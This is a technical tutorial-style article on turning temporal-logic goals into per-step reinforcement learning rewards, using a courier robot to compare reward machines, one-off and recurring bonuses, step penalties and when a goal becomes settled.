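# Turning temporal goals into per-step rewards, and when the reward keeps growing after the goal is settled

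## Temporal goals, rewards and the moment a goal is settled

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to act. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it learns to make the total or average of these numbers large. A temporal goal is a condition that a whole course of events either meets or fails, such as "eventually deliver the parcel" or "never enter the wet area". Designers therefore usually translate a temporal goal into rewards before training an agent to pursue it. Errors in this translation can be easy to miss. The agent may collect reward repeatedly for something it only had to do once, or have a reason to hurry that the goal never gave it. These problems depend largely on when the goal is settled, meaning that later events can no longer change whether it is met, and on what reward the agent can still collect after that.

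Temporal goals are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to specify how programs should behave. LTL also fits many control problems closely. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives two textbook examples. The goal in Cart-Pole, where a moving cart balances a pole, amounts to "the pole always stays up", and the goal in Mountain-Car amounts to "the car eventually reaches the goal".

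### A courier, its runs and its returns

Suppose a courier robot in an office building starts at a depot with a parcel and moves one square per step. It hands the parcel over when it first reaches a customer's door. It must eventually deliver the parcel and never enter a wet area beside the corridor. Its wheels slip, so a move sometimes carries it to a neighbouring square instead of the intended one.

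The standard model of such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (here, the squares), a set of actions, a starting state, and a probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A run is the resulting sequence of states and actions, s₀ a₀ s₁ a₁ …, which can be finite or endless. Each state has labels ("door", "wet", "depot") for the facts that hold there.

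A policy is a rule for choosing the next action, possibly at random, based on the run so far. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) uses the whole run because the current state may not be enough. For example, a courier in the corridor should head for the door if it still has the parcel, but otherwise only has to stay dry, even though it stands on the same square in both cases. Once the policy is fixed, every possible set of runs has a definite probability.

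The return turns a run's rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … into a single number, in one of three ways:

- the plain total, r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …
- the discounted total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies below 1 and shrinks a reward for each step of delay
- the long-run average, the limit of (r₀ + … + rₜ₋₁)/t as t grows

Suppose the courier reaches the door at step 10 of an endless run, and we score that same run with two different rewards. A one-off reward of 1 on arrival gives an undiscounted total of 1, a discounted total of about 0.35 with γ = 0.9, and a long-run average of 0. A reward of 1 at step 10 and every step after it gives an undiscounted total that grows without limit, a discounted total of about 3.5, and a long-run average of 1.

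### What the formulas mean

On an endless run, three formulas cover most of what follows.

- F g ("eventually g") holds if g is true at some step.
- G s ("always s") holds if s is true at every step.
- GF g ("infinitely often g") holds if, after every step, g is still true at some later one.

F and G are duals because s always holds exactly when "not s" never holds. The courier's goal is both F door and G not-wet. GF depot would require the courier to keep returning to the depot forever.

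Training runs are finite, though, and LTLf is a version of the logic for finite runs. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) uses it because the episodes in its experiments end at a fixed step. The formulas look the same but cover only the steps up to and including the last one. F g then means that g holds at some step of the run, and G s means that s holds at every step. GF g becomes equivalent to "g holds at the last step", because no later step remains in which g could hold. If g means being at the depot, a courier that visits the depot a hundred times but ends the run in the corridor fails GF g.

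An LTLf formula can also be evaluated after each step, on the run so far. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) builds rewards this way: the agent receives a formula's reward at every step where the run so far satisfies the formula. For F door, the courier receives no reward before reaching the door, then receives it at every step from arrival on. For G not-wet, the courier receives the reward at every step from the first until getting wet.

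*Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic called LTLf+ that makes explicit how to get from this stream of verdicts back to a goal on an endless run. LTLf+ takes a finite-run formula and requires it to hold on some prefix of the endless run (a prefix is the run cut off at some step), on every prefix, or on infinitely many. Applied to the formula "g holds at the last step", these requirements give F g, G g and GF g respectively. All three goals therefore use the same stream of verdicts and differ only in how they combine them. A plain total always adds the verdicts, whichever goal the designer had in mind.

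### True so far, and settled

A verdict on the run so far may still change. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses four verdicts to monitor business processes as they run: temporarily satisfied, permanently satisfied, temporarily violated and permanently violated. A dry courier halfway down the corridor temporarily satisfies "never wet" and temporarily violates "eventually door". Reaching the door permanently satisfies "eventually door", and stepping into the wet area permanently violates "never wet".

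A goal is settled when its verdict is permanent. In an endless run, this happens once the steps so far form a good or bad prefix, a distinction that goes back to the logicians Kupferman and Vardi. A prefix is good for a goal if every endless continuation of it meets the goal, and bad if none does. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) call both kinds definitive in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, and have checked their theory of them in the proof assistant Isabelle. A settled goal stays settled as the run goes on, because any continuation of a longer prefix is also a continuation of the shorter one.

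Once g has occurred, every continuation satisfies F g, so the prefix is good. No prefix is bad, because g could always occur at the next step. A run can therefore settle F g only as true. A courier that circles the corridor forever never delivers, but no step settles its goal as false.

G s is the reverse. The first step without s makes the prefix bad. No prefix is good, because s could always fail at the next step, so the goal remains unsettled even after a courier has stayed dry for a million steps.

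No finite prefix settles GF g, because any prefix can be extended to meet the goal, with g holding at every later step, or to fail it, with g never holding again. The same is true of "every request eventually gets an answer", which Amjad and colleagues use as their example of a goal that no monitor could ever decide.

A goal with a deadline, such as "g within k steps", is settled as true when g first occurs, or as false at step k if g has not occurred by then. Yang and colleagues call such goals finitary, meaning that after a fixed number of steps, the prefix alone determines whether the goal is met.

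| Goal, on an endless run | Can settle as true | Can settle as false |
|---|---|---|
| F door | on arrival | never |
| G not-wet | never | on entering the wet area |
| GF depot | never | never |
| door within k steps | on arrival | at step k |
| dry until door | on arrival, if dry before | on getting wet first |
| F door and G not-wet | never | on entering the wet area |

The last row is the courier's actual goal. Delivery does not settle it, because the courier could still roll into the wet area afterward and fail the run. If the designer only cares about the trip out, the right formula is "dry until door", which arrival settles because nothing the courier does later can change the result.

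Checking each part of a formula separately does not always show whether the whole formula is settled. Amjad and colleagues give the example "eventually a, or eventually not a". This formula is settled as true before the first step, because any step will make one half true, but neither half is settled by itself at that point.

All of this assumes that runs never end. If a run does end and LTLf applies, the last step settles any goal still open. A parcel not yet delivered counts as a failure, and having stayed dry throughout counts as a success. An agent that can end its own run therefore has some control over the verdict.

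### When the environment settles a goal

The definitions of good and bad prefixes so far consider every possible sequence of later labels, including those that the building makes impossible. Suppose the courier slips into a stairwell that it cannot climb out of, with the parcel still on board. Under these definitions, F door is still unsettled because "door" could be the next label, even though the courier can no longer reach the door.

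Planning researchers call such a state a dead end. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) defines it as a state from which the best achievable probability of reaching the goal is 0. This matches settlement exactly, because if any path of possible moves led from the state to the door, a policy that tried to follow it would reach the door with some positive probability. A best probability of 0 therefore means that every continuation fails. The environment can thus settle F g as false, which the formula alone never does.

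It can also supply the other missing verdicts. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines good and bad prefixes relative to a model of the system, so that only continuations the system can produce count. In one of his examples, a system runs normally until either an error or a recovery occurs, and after that neither can occur again. Once the recovery has occurred, "no error ever" is settled as true. Similarly, G not-wet would be settled as true for the courier if a fire door locked behind it and permanently shut off the wet area.

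The drawback is dependence on the model. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) gives an example in which an observer who misses some events needs assumptions about the system to reach any verdict, and with them can conclude at time 16 that the property is true. The method also needs an extra verdict for when the observations contradict the assumptions. A learning agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities, so it may well be in a dead end without any sign that the goal can no longer be met.

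From here on, a goal is "settled" when its outcome is the same in every continuation that the environment allows, whichever actions the agent takes. It is not enough that the agent's current policy would succeed.

### What a run is worth

A temporal goal gives each run a value of 1 if the run meets it and 0 if not. A policy's value is the expected value of its runs. Because each run's value is 0 or 1, this expectation is the probability that a run meets the goal, called the satisfaction probability. Yang and colleagues define the objective this way, as do Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, who also present the expected discounted return as a separate objective.

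A courier that meets its goal in 90 runs out of 100 scores 0.9, whether its deliveries take 20 steps or 2,000. No run can make up for another's failure, however long it lasts. Once the goal is settled in a run, nothing the agent does afterwards changes that run's value.

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares two policies to show that long-run average reward can rank policies differently from the probability of satisfying the goal. In a courier version of the example, the goal is GF depot. The first policy is certain to visit the depot every tenth step, so its satisfaction probability is 1. With probability 0.5, the second policy is at the depot at every step, and otherwise it never gets there, so its satisfaction probability is 0.5. If the reward is 1 for each step at the depot, the first policy averages 0.1 per step in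 the long run and the second has an expected average of 0.5, so the second ranks higher even though it is less likely to satisfy the goal.

This all-or-nothing value limits how much a run can count for, but it does not depend on why the run succeeded. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* discusses the standard trap, a goal of the form "whenever there is a request, a grant eventually follows", which holds trivially if no request ever comes. In the same way, a courier told to deliver whenever a customer calls meets the goal without delivering anything if the phones are dead. The flaw is in the goal, so a faithful translation into rewards will reproduce it.

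Yang and colleagues prove a limit on learning the satisfaction probability directly. They ask for a learning algorithm that, after a bounded number of interactions, returns a nearly optimal policy with high probability, and they require the bound to hold for any transition probabilities. Such an algorithm exists for a goal exactly when the goal is finitary.

An example with F g shows why. In each of two environments, one action leads to the goal with a tiny probability p per step, and the other leads to a trap with the same probability. The environments differ only in which action is which. Until the agent has seen one of these rare moves, it can only guess which action leads to the goal, and the chance of seeing one in N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at one in a million and N at ten thousand, that is about 1 per cent. For any N the algorithm chooses, p can be so small that the agent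 will probably still be guessing after N steps.

Discounted rewards do have guarantees of this kind, as Alur and colleagues note, which is one reason to translate goals into them. But no algorithm for F g can have such a guarantee, so a translation that leads to one must have changed the goal.

### Three checks on a translation

Three checks determine whether a reward keeps the character of its goal, and a reward can pass some and fail others.

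1. **Optimality.** Every policy that maximises return must also maximise satisfaction probability. Alur and colleagues call this an optimality-preserving translation. Because the designer does not know the transition probabilities, they require it to hold for all of them. The translation may drop some of the goal's best policies, for instance the slow ones, but it may not let in a policy that falls short of the best.
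2. **Bounded return.** Two numbers, fixed in advance, must enclose the return of every run, however long the run lasts.
3. **Nothing to gain after settlement.** Once a run has settled the goal, every continuation must bring the same further reward. The amount need not be zero, as long as the agent cannot change it.

The third check never applies to GF g, because no finite sequence of steps can settle that goal based on the formula alone. For the courier's full goal, the check applies once the courier has entered the wet area or reached a dead end, but not after an ordinary delivery.

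The simpler goal F door shows how the three checks can give different results. Here, runs are endless and the return is the undiscounted sum of rewards. A reward of 1, given only the first time the agent reaches the door, passes all three checks because each run's return equals the 1 or 0 that the goal assigns to it.

Suppose the courier also receives a one-time reward of 0.5 for radioing in a report after the delivery, and that the radio always works. Every return lies between 0 and 1.5. The best policies still maximise the chance of delivery, since each delivery is now worth 1.5 to a courier that reports it. But the third check fails, because the courier has a reason to use the radio after its goal is settled, and that reason comes only from the reward.

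Suppose instead that the courier receives 1 − t/100 on arrival at step t, or nothing if it arrives after step 100. The return stays between 0 and 1, and no reward comes after the goal is settled, but this reward fails the first check. A shortcut past the stairwell reaches the door at step 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise never, so it earns 0.81 on average. A detour that always arrives at step 30 earns 0.7. The shortcut therefore earns more, even though it loses one parcel in ten.

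The final option is to give a reward of 1 at every step from arrival on. The total then has no upper limit, so the second check fails. The first check fails too, because any policy with some chance of arriving has an infinite expected return, and one that delivers 1 per cent of the time scores the same as one that always delivers. The third check still passes, but only because the runs are endless and the rewards continue after arrival whatever the courier does. If the courier could decide when a run stops, it could change the total, and would have a reason to keep the run going long after the parcel had arrived.

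## From formula to automaton to reward machine

The standard automatic translation of F door also produces a reward of 1 at every step from arrival onward. It turns the formula into an automaton, joins the automaton to the environment, and then attaches rewards to the automaton's moves. Only this last step makes the reward repeat.

### Giving the reward a memory

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the latest state and action. A reward for a temporal goal often depends on earlier steps too. For instance, you can't tell from the courier's current square whether the courier has already delivered the parcel.

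In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove proposed a general remedy. The designer writes each behaviour worth rewarding as a temporal formula, and an algorithm adds just enough history to the states that the current state determines the reward. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2006), Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues note that rewarding only the first achievement of a goal takes just one extra bit, which records whether the goal has already been true. Later work mostly keeps this history in an automaton.

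### An automaton for the courier

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states Q, a starting state q₀, an input alphabet Σ, a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and input, and a set of accepting states. Here each input is the set of labels that hold after a move. With the labels "door" and "wet", there are four possible inputs: neither, door alone, wet alone, or both. The DFA accepts a finite run if the last input leaves it in an accepting state.

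One way to build the automaton is to work out, after each step, what the rest of the run must still satisfy. The courier starts with "F door and G not-wet". A step with neither label leaves the formula unchanged. Reaching the door dry leaves only "G not-wet". A wet step leaves "false", because no continuation can then satisfy the goal. These are the only three formulas that can remain, so three states are enough.

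| State | What remains | Next state if neither label holds | If door alone holds | If wet holds | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| carrying | F door and G not-wet | carrying | delivered | failed | no |
| delivered | G not-wet | delivered | delivered | failed | yes |
| failed | false | failed | failed | failed | no |

A state is accepting if a run that stopped there would meet the goal. "Failed" is a sink, but "delivered" is not, since the courier can still get wet. The automaton for F door alone has an accepting sink, which it enters when the courier reaches the door. The automaton for G not-wet alone starts in its accepting state and leaves it permanently on the first wet step.

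Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi give a systematic version of this procedure in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (2018). Each automaton state is a set of formulas still to satisfy. In the worst case, the DFA is doubly exponential in the size of the formula, though they report that it is usually manageable.

### The product with the building

The automaton product pairs every square s with every automaton state q. When an action moves the courier from s to s′, the automaton reads the labels of s′, written L(s′), and moves too:

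P′((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The automaton adds no randomness and doesn't affect where the wheels slip. A building with 50 squares gives at most 150 joint states. The corridor square now appears as (corridor, carrying) and (corridor, delivered), so a policy needs only the current joint state to tell the two situations apart.

A reward that depends on the automaton's state is Markovian on the product, so standard algorithms apply. Bacchus and colleagues showed that an optimal policy for the enlarged process is also optimal for the original one with its history-dependent rewards. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues point out in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers* (2020) that an agent can run an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning as if the environment were already the product, so nobody has to build the product in full. A small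 program updates the automaton after every step and shows the agent the automaton's state alongside the square.

### Reward machines

*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines so that a learner could exploit the structure of its reward function instead of treating it as a black box. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) defined them as a kind of Mealy machine, an automaton that produces an output on every transition.

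A Mealy machine is a tuple ⟨Q, q₀, Σ, R, δ, ρ⟩. The states Q, starting state q₀, inputs Σ and transition function δ are as in a DFA. R is a finite set of outputs, and the output function ρ assigns one to each pair of a state and an input. A reward machine is a Mealy machine whose inputs are sets of labels and whose outputs are reward functions, each of which gives a number for every (s, a, s′). Often these functions are constants, so the machine in effect outputs a number at each step, and Toro Icarte and colleagues call such machines simple.

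A reward machine needs only one state to express any Markovian reward. With more states, it can distinguish any histories that regular expressions over the labels can distinguish. It cannot keep an unlimited count, such as the number of times the courier has been to the depot.

A designer can draw such a machine by hand. Toro Icarte and colleagues do this for a robot that must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. Picking up the coffee moves the machine to a second state and gives a reward of 0. Reaching the office from there gives a reward of 1 and moves the machine to a sink state. The robot receives the 1 only once because the designers set the reward on the sink's self-loop to 0.

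Camacho and colleagues also give a rule that produces the machine automatically. The designer supplies pairs (r : φ), where r is a number and φ a formula. The machine takes over the states and transitions of the DFA for φ, and its output is

ρ(q, σ) = r if δ(q, σ) is an accepting state, and 0 otherwise.

For several formulas, the DFAs run side by side and the machine adds up their outputs. If the DFAs have m₁, …, mₙ states, the combined machine needs at most m₁ × … × mₙ states. Camacho and colleagues prove that this machine gives exactly the reward that the pairs define. This holds because, after any number of steps, the DFA for φ is in an accepting state if and only if the run so far satisfies φ, so the machine adds r to the reward at exactly those steps.

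### Where the repetition enters

The proof shows that the translation correctly implements the pair (r : φ), which gives reward r for every prefix that satisfies φ. A run can have many such prefixes. In the machine, this appears as a self-loop on an accepting state. Taking the loop counts as entering the state, so it earns r again.

De Giacomo and colleagues draw the machine for "eventually a" with reward 1. It has two states. The transition between them, taken on the first a, gives a reward of 1, and the loop on the second state gives 1 at every step after that. Changing the loop's reward to 0 makes the reward one-off but leaves the states, transitions and accepting state the same, so the automaton alone does not show which of the two the designer wanted.

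Suppose a courier's run lasts ten steps. The courier is at the door at steps 4 and 7 and gets wet at step 9. Each formula has a reward of 1.

| Formula | Steps that pay | Total | Does the whole run satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the door now | 4, 7 | 2 | no |
| F door | 4 to 10 | 7 | yes |
| G not-wet | 1 to 8 | 8 | no |
| F door and G not-wet | 4 to 8 | 5 | no |

The highest total belongs to a goal that the run fails. The wet step stops the payments for G not-wet without taking any back.

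F door has a different problem. If every run lasts exactly 100 steps, a courier that arrives at step t collects a total reward of 101 − t. This is nearly 100 times the earlier reward of 1 − t/100, and it again favours the risky shortcut, which averages 81.9 against 71 for the safe detour. A one-off reward of 1 would favour the detour. The courier cannot change the remaining rewards after it arrives, but it can collect more of them by arriving earlier.

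De Giacomo and colleagues offer finer control with what they call monitoring rewards. The designer picks one number for each of the four monitoring verdicts (temporarily or permanently true or false). They prove that once the verdict is permanent, the agent receives the same number at every later step. For Mountain-Car they choose −1 while "eventually reach the goal" is temporarily false and 0 once it is permanently true, so the total reward stops changing after success. But no choice of the four numbers turns F door into a one-off reward, because the machine gives the same reward at every step after arrival as it does on arrival.

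Their own taxi example shows how easily this goes wrong. The taxi must pick up a passenger and later drop them off, and the designer sets the permanently-true number to +20. The machine then gives a reward of 20 at the drop-off and at every following step, unless the run ends there, as it does in the usual version of the task. The example also specifies a penalty of 10 for illegal pick-ups and drop-offs, attached to the temporarily-true position of "eventually a bad action". The first bad action makes that formula permanently true, so it is never temporarily true and the penalty never applies. Moving the −10 to the permanently-true position would penalize the taxi at every step after its first mistake. The formula "a bad action at the last step" would penalize each mistake once.

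### Formulas that pay only once

If the rule pays every satisfying prefix, one way to get a single payment is to write a formula that only one prefix satisfies. Brafman and colleagues do this in LDLf, an extension of LTLf with regular expressions. An expression describes the run so far from beginning to end, with a semicolon for "followed by" and a star for "any number of times". Three of their examples cover the cases that matter here:

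- ¬g\*; g means some number of steps without g and then g, with nothing after it. It pays only at the first g.
- true\*; g; true\* means that g has occurred somewhere. It pays at every step from the first g on.
- g\* means that g has held at every step. It pays for as long as g has always held.

The DFA for the first expression needs three states: waiting, just arrived, and afterwards. Only "just arrived" is accepting, and every move from it leads to "afterwards", a sink with reward 0. A Mealy machine can merge these last two states because every transition out of either gives reward 0. The result is the two-state machine with reward 1 on the edge and 0 on the loop.

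Bacchus and colleagues had already described the choice in 1996, using a logic that refers to the past. Their simplest reward formula is true whenever the goal holds, and they note that it gives the agent an incentive to keep the goal true constantly. "In many cases, this is not the intended effect," they write. Their alternatives are to reward only the first state where the goal holds, reward every state from then on, or reward the goal at most once every k steps.

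Bacchus and colleagues also find that an agent can be rewarded more than once for responding to a single request. Suppose the courier earns a reward for being at the door within k steps of a customer's call. If it arrives quickly and stays there, it can collect up to k rewards for one call. To prevent this, they add the condition that the courier has not been at the door since the call.

Thiébaux and colleagues put the moment of payment into the formula itself. They add a symbol, "$", which they read as "The reward is received now". U means "until", in a weak sense that does not require the second condition ever to come true. For the courier, their formulas become:

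- G(door → $), a reward at every step spent at the door
- G(door → G $), a reward at every step from the first arrival on
- ¬door U (door ∧ $), a reward at the first arrival only
- $ U wet, a reward at every step until the courier gets wet

The procedure gives a reward only when the formula requires one. After the first arrival, ¬door U (door ∧ $) has no requirements left, so it drops out of the calculation and can never cause another reward. The notation shows whether a reward is recurring or one-off, but it also permits formulas that make no sense as rewards. For example, "if the door comes next, $" would require a reward now for something that has not happened yet. Thiébaux and colleagues therefore restrict designers to formulas without such problems, which they call reward-normal. Brafman and colleagues prefer LDLf, partly because the "$" language has more complicated semantics and is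 little used elsewhere.

Camacho and colleagues run into double payment with the same coffee task that Toro Icarte and colleagues solved by hand. Their LTLf formula has three parts:

G ¬decoration ∧ F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G(coffee → G(office ↔ final))

The first two parts give the task, which is to avoid the decorations, get the coffee, and then reach the office. The third part uses "final", which is true only at the last step of the run. It requires the robot, once it has the coffee, to be at the office at the last step and at no other. Camacho and colleagues say they added this part so that the robot does not get a second reward for being in the office.

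It works because each prefix has its own last step. When the robot first arrives with the coffee, the arrival is the last step so far, and the formula holds. One step later, the arrival is no longer the last step, so the formula becomes false and stays false.

With this clause, however, the formula no longer states the task, since a robot that delivers the coffee and then keeps moving violates it. Using the same formula to measure success over complete episodes would count those deliveries as failures. The clause also weakens the part about decorations. After the delivery, the formula is permanently false whatever the robot does, so the robot can step on decorations without penalty. In effect, "never step on a decoration" has become "don't step on one before delivering". For the courier, this is the difference between "F door and G not-wet" and "dry until door". No single reward on arrival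 can be right for the first, stricter goal, because arrival does not settle it.

### Rewarding complete runs only

Another option is to pay nothing until the run is over and then judge it as a whole. Brafman and colleagues define the value of a complete run as the sum of the rewards for the formulas it satisfies, and they get this from the same product construction with a few changes:

1. Add a special action, "stop".
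2. Add a proposition, "done", and let the only effect of "stop" be to make it true.
3. Allow no further action once "done" is true.
4. Replace each reward formula φ with "done and φ", so that φ counts only at the end.

Each formula now gives its reward at most once. With a single formula and a reward of 1, the undiscounted return of a stopped run is 1 if the run satisfies the formula and 0 if not. The expected return is then the probability of satisfying the formula, provided the goal is about runs that the agent ends itself.

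The change can alter the best behaviour considerably. Suppose the courier has one reward for "at the door now" and another for "at the depot now". If every prefix counts, it can collect both repeatedly by going back and forth. If only the complete run counts, it can collect only one, because it has to end in one place. In that case, as Brafman and colleagues put it, the agent gets no credit for formulas it made true in the past.

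The stop action also lets the agent choose when to end the episode and receive the verdict. For G not-wet, the best policy is to stop immediately at the depot. For "F door and G not-wet", it is to deliver and then stop before the courier can get wet. This is fine if the job ends with the delivery, but not if the designer wanted the courier to stay dry for a whole shift.

The agent also still has an incentive to press stop after the goal is settled. A courier that has made its delivery but never presses stop earns nothing, even though F door is already settled as true. This incentive resembles the reward for radioing in a report, except that here the whole reward depends on the extra action. If every run must end in a stop, the incentive disappears.

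### How machines from 2026 pay

Recent work has extended the range of formulas that designers can start from, but it has not made single payment the default.

*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) builds reward machines from formulas whose basic conditions are first-order statements, such as "the robot is within distance r of the object, the object's ID is H123 and its weight is below 10". With ordinary LTLf, someone would have to write a program to detect each such condition. The paper instead replaces each condition with a simple proposition and uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether such statements hold, to evaluate it at each step. The remaining steps, building a DFA and taking a product, are standard. The paper tests the method on a simulated car that had to pass one or two checkpoints and then reach a target or park in a given spot, and on a simulated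 robot arm.

Olivieri and colleagues define the reward as a yes-or-no value at each step and give no rule that limits it to a single step. Their parking tasks are all "eventually" formulas, so the accepting states are sinks. In a 200-step episode, a car that finished at step 50 would collect 151 rewards if the episode continued and one if it ended there. They refer in passing to accepting states as terminal, which suggests that the episode ends, but in that case the reward is limited by the end of the episode rather than by the machine.

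*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) starts from a logic for real-valued measurements and real time, which can express goals such as "whenever the robot leaves this region, it returns within one second". The automaton has a clock, and the machine's memory stores clock readings as well as automaton states. It can be in several states at once, with weights that sum to 1.

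This machine is designed to give rewards repeatedly. At each step, it gives a reward of r when all the weight is on accepting states, and proportionally less otherwise. The discount factor is 1 − r in accepting states and 1 − r² elsewhere, a scheme that comes from work on Büchi automata, which accept infinite runs that return to an accepting state infinitely often. If every step of an infinite run gives the full reward, the return is r + (1 − r)r + (1 − r)²r + … = 1, and no run can have a higher return.

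Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. But a return of 1 requires the full reward at every step, including the first. For F door, a courier that starts away from the door spends some steps in a non-accepting state, so its return is always below 1 and the guarantee does not apply.

The courier's choice of route then depends on r. With r = 0.1, each step before arrival multiplies the return by 0.99. The shortcut is worth 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.81, and the detour 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, so the courier still takes the shortcut, which loses one parcel in ten. With r = 0.01, the factor per step is 0.9999. The shortcut is then worth about 0.90 and the detour about 1.00, so the courier takes the detour.

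## Rewards for reaching a goal once

Designers usually encode F g, the goal that g holds at some step, with a one-off bonus when g first holds, a bonus at every step after that, or a penalty of 1 at every step until g holds. Let T be the step at which g first holds, with T = ∞ if it never does. All returns below are undiscounted totals, because discounting and averaging change some of the results.

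Suppose the courier can take two routes to the door. On the fast route, the courier reaches the door at step 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends up in the stairwell and never delivers the parcel. On the slow route, the courier always reaches the door at step 40. The probability of satisfying F door is 0.8 on the fast route and 1 on the slow route, so the slow route is better by this measure.

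| Encoding | Return if g first holds at step T | Return if g never holds | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off bonus of 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Bonus of 1 at every step after g, runs of 100 steps | 100 − T | 0 | 72 | 60 |
| Penalty of 1 per step until g, endless runs | −T | −∞ | −∞ | −40 |

As before, the one-off bonus passes all three checks, but it gives the courier no reason to arrive sooner. From a square where delivery is certain, a step away from the door has the same value as a step towards it, so a courier that breaks ties badly could circle forever.

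Computing the values is also harder with a one-off bonus and no discounting. The usual method repeatedly sets each state's value to the best expected value among its successors, so two neighbouring squares can each keep a value of 1 because the other has it, even if neither leads to the door. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* adds a step that finds such traps and corrects their values.

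### The recurring bonus and its horizon

With runs of 100 steps, the fast route collects 90 payments with probability 0.8, which averages 0.8 × 90 = 72. The slow route always collects 60. The recurring bonus therefore picks the route that loses one parcel in five, and fails the first check. (The standard reward machine also pays on the arrival step itself, which adds 1 to the return of every successful run but doesn't change the ranking here.)

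The ranking depends on the length of the run. In a run of H steps, the fast route earns 0.8(H − 10) and the slow route earns H − 40, so the slow route ranks higher only if H is above 160. If the fast route succeeded 99 times in 100, H would have to be above 3,010, and no single H is large enough for the slow route to rank higher in every building.

The recurring bonus passes the other two checks when every run has the same fixed length H, since the return then lies between 0 and H. A variant that gives reward only while g holds fails the third check, because the courier has to stay at the door to keep receiving it.

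It helps to look at P(T ≤ k), the probability that the courier has arrived by step k. The payment at step k + 1 happens exactly when the courier has arrived by step k, so the expected recurring bonus is

P(T ≤ 0) + P(T ≤ 1) + … + P(T ≤ H − 1).

The bonus adds up the chances of meeting H deadlines. The fast route is more likely to meet deadlines from 10 to 39, and the slow route is more likely to meet those from 40 on. The probability of satisfying F door is the limit of P(T ≤ k) as k grows, which is higher for the slow route.

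*Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) compares policies across all deadlines at once. One policy dominates another if, at every step, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at some step it is strictly better on one of these measures. Neither of the courier's routes dominates the other. The paper treats such policies as incomparable, because it is unclear whether, say, a 50 per cent higher chance of reaching the goal justifies a 20 per cent longer expected journey. F g settles that question, because under it any gain in the probability of reaching the goal outweighs any delay.

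### A penalty for every step

De Giacomo and colleagues chose the third encoding for Mountain-Car. It passes the third check because the penalties end on arrival, but it fails the second because the total has no lower limit before then.

Its expected return is −E[T], the negative of the expected arrival time, which can also be written as

−(P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + P(T > 2) + …).

If a policy has any probability of never reaching the goal, each of these terms is at least that probability, so the sum is infinite. A single run that never reaches the goal therefore outweighs any number of successful runs.

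Whether the penalty fits F g depends on the environment. If the environment has finitely many states and some policy is certain to arrive, then some policy also has a finite expected arrival time. Every policy that maximises the return must then be certain to arrive, which makes it optimal for F g, and must have the shortest expected arrival time of all such policies. This is why the penalty leads to the courier's slow route.

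If every policy has some chance of failure, they all score −∞, so a policy that delivers 99 per cent of the time ties with one that delivers 1 per cent. The step penalty therefore fails the first check, which requires a translation to work for all transition probabilities.

A time limit changes the result again. Suppose every run stops after 100 steps, so that a failed run returns −100. Under the step penalty, the fast route now averages −(0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100) = −28 and the slow route −40, so the fast route scores higher. These returns are 100 below the 72 and 60 that the routes earn under the recurring bonus. With a limit of H steps, every run's return under the penalty equals its return under the recurring bonus minus H, so the two encodings rank all policies identically. A designer might choose a step penalty because it rules out policies that may never reach the goal, but it no longer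 does so if runs are cut off at a fixed length and the cutoff is counted as the end.

### Putting a price on failure

The time limit in effect sets a penalty for failure, and a designer can also set that penalty directly. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* assigns a finite penalty D to reaching a dead end. If D is the total penalty for a failed run, the fast route's average penalty is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × D. The slow route has a lower average penalty when D is above 160, the same threshold as for the horizon.

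Two examples from that paper show when a finite penalty for failure makes sense. Someone with a ticket for a concert in another city can hire a business jet, or take a much cheaper regular flight with a connection they might miss. Missing the concert loses them only the price of the ticket, so the risk can be worth taking. Climbers on Mount Everest can die if they fail, and they may assign death an infinite penalty. Every route then has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't rank the routes. For such cases the paper proposes first maximising the probability of success, then minimising expected cost among the policies that achieve that maximum.

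The two approaches can lead to the same policy if D is high enough, because the policy with the lowest total penalty is then also one of the most likely to succeed. But the required value of D depends on the environment, so no single value passes the first check everywhere.

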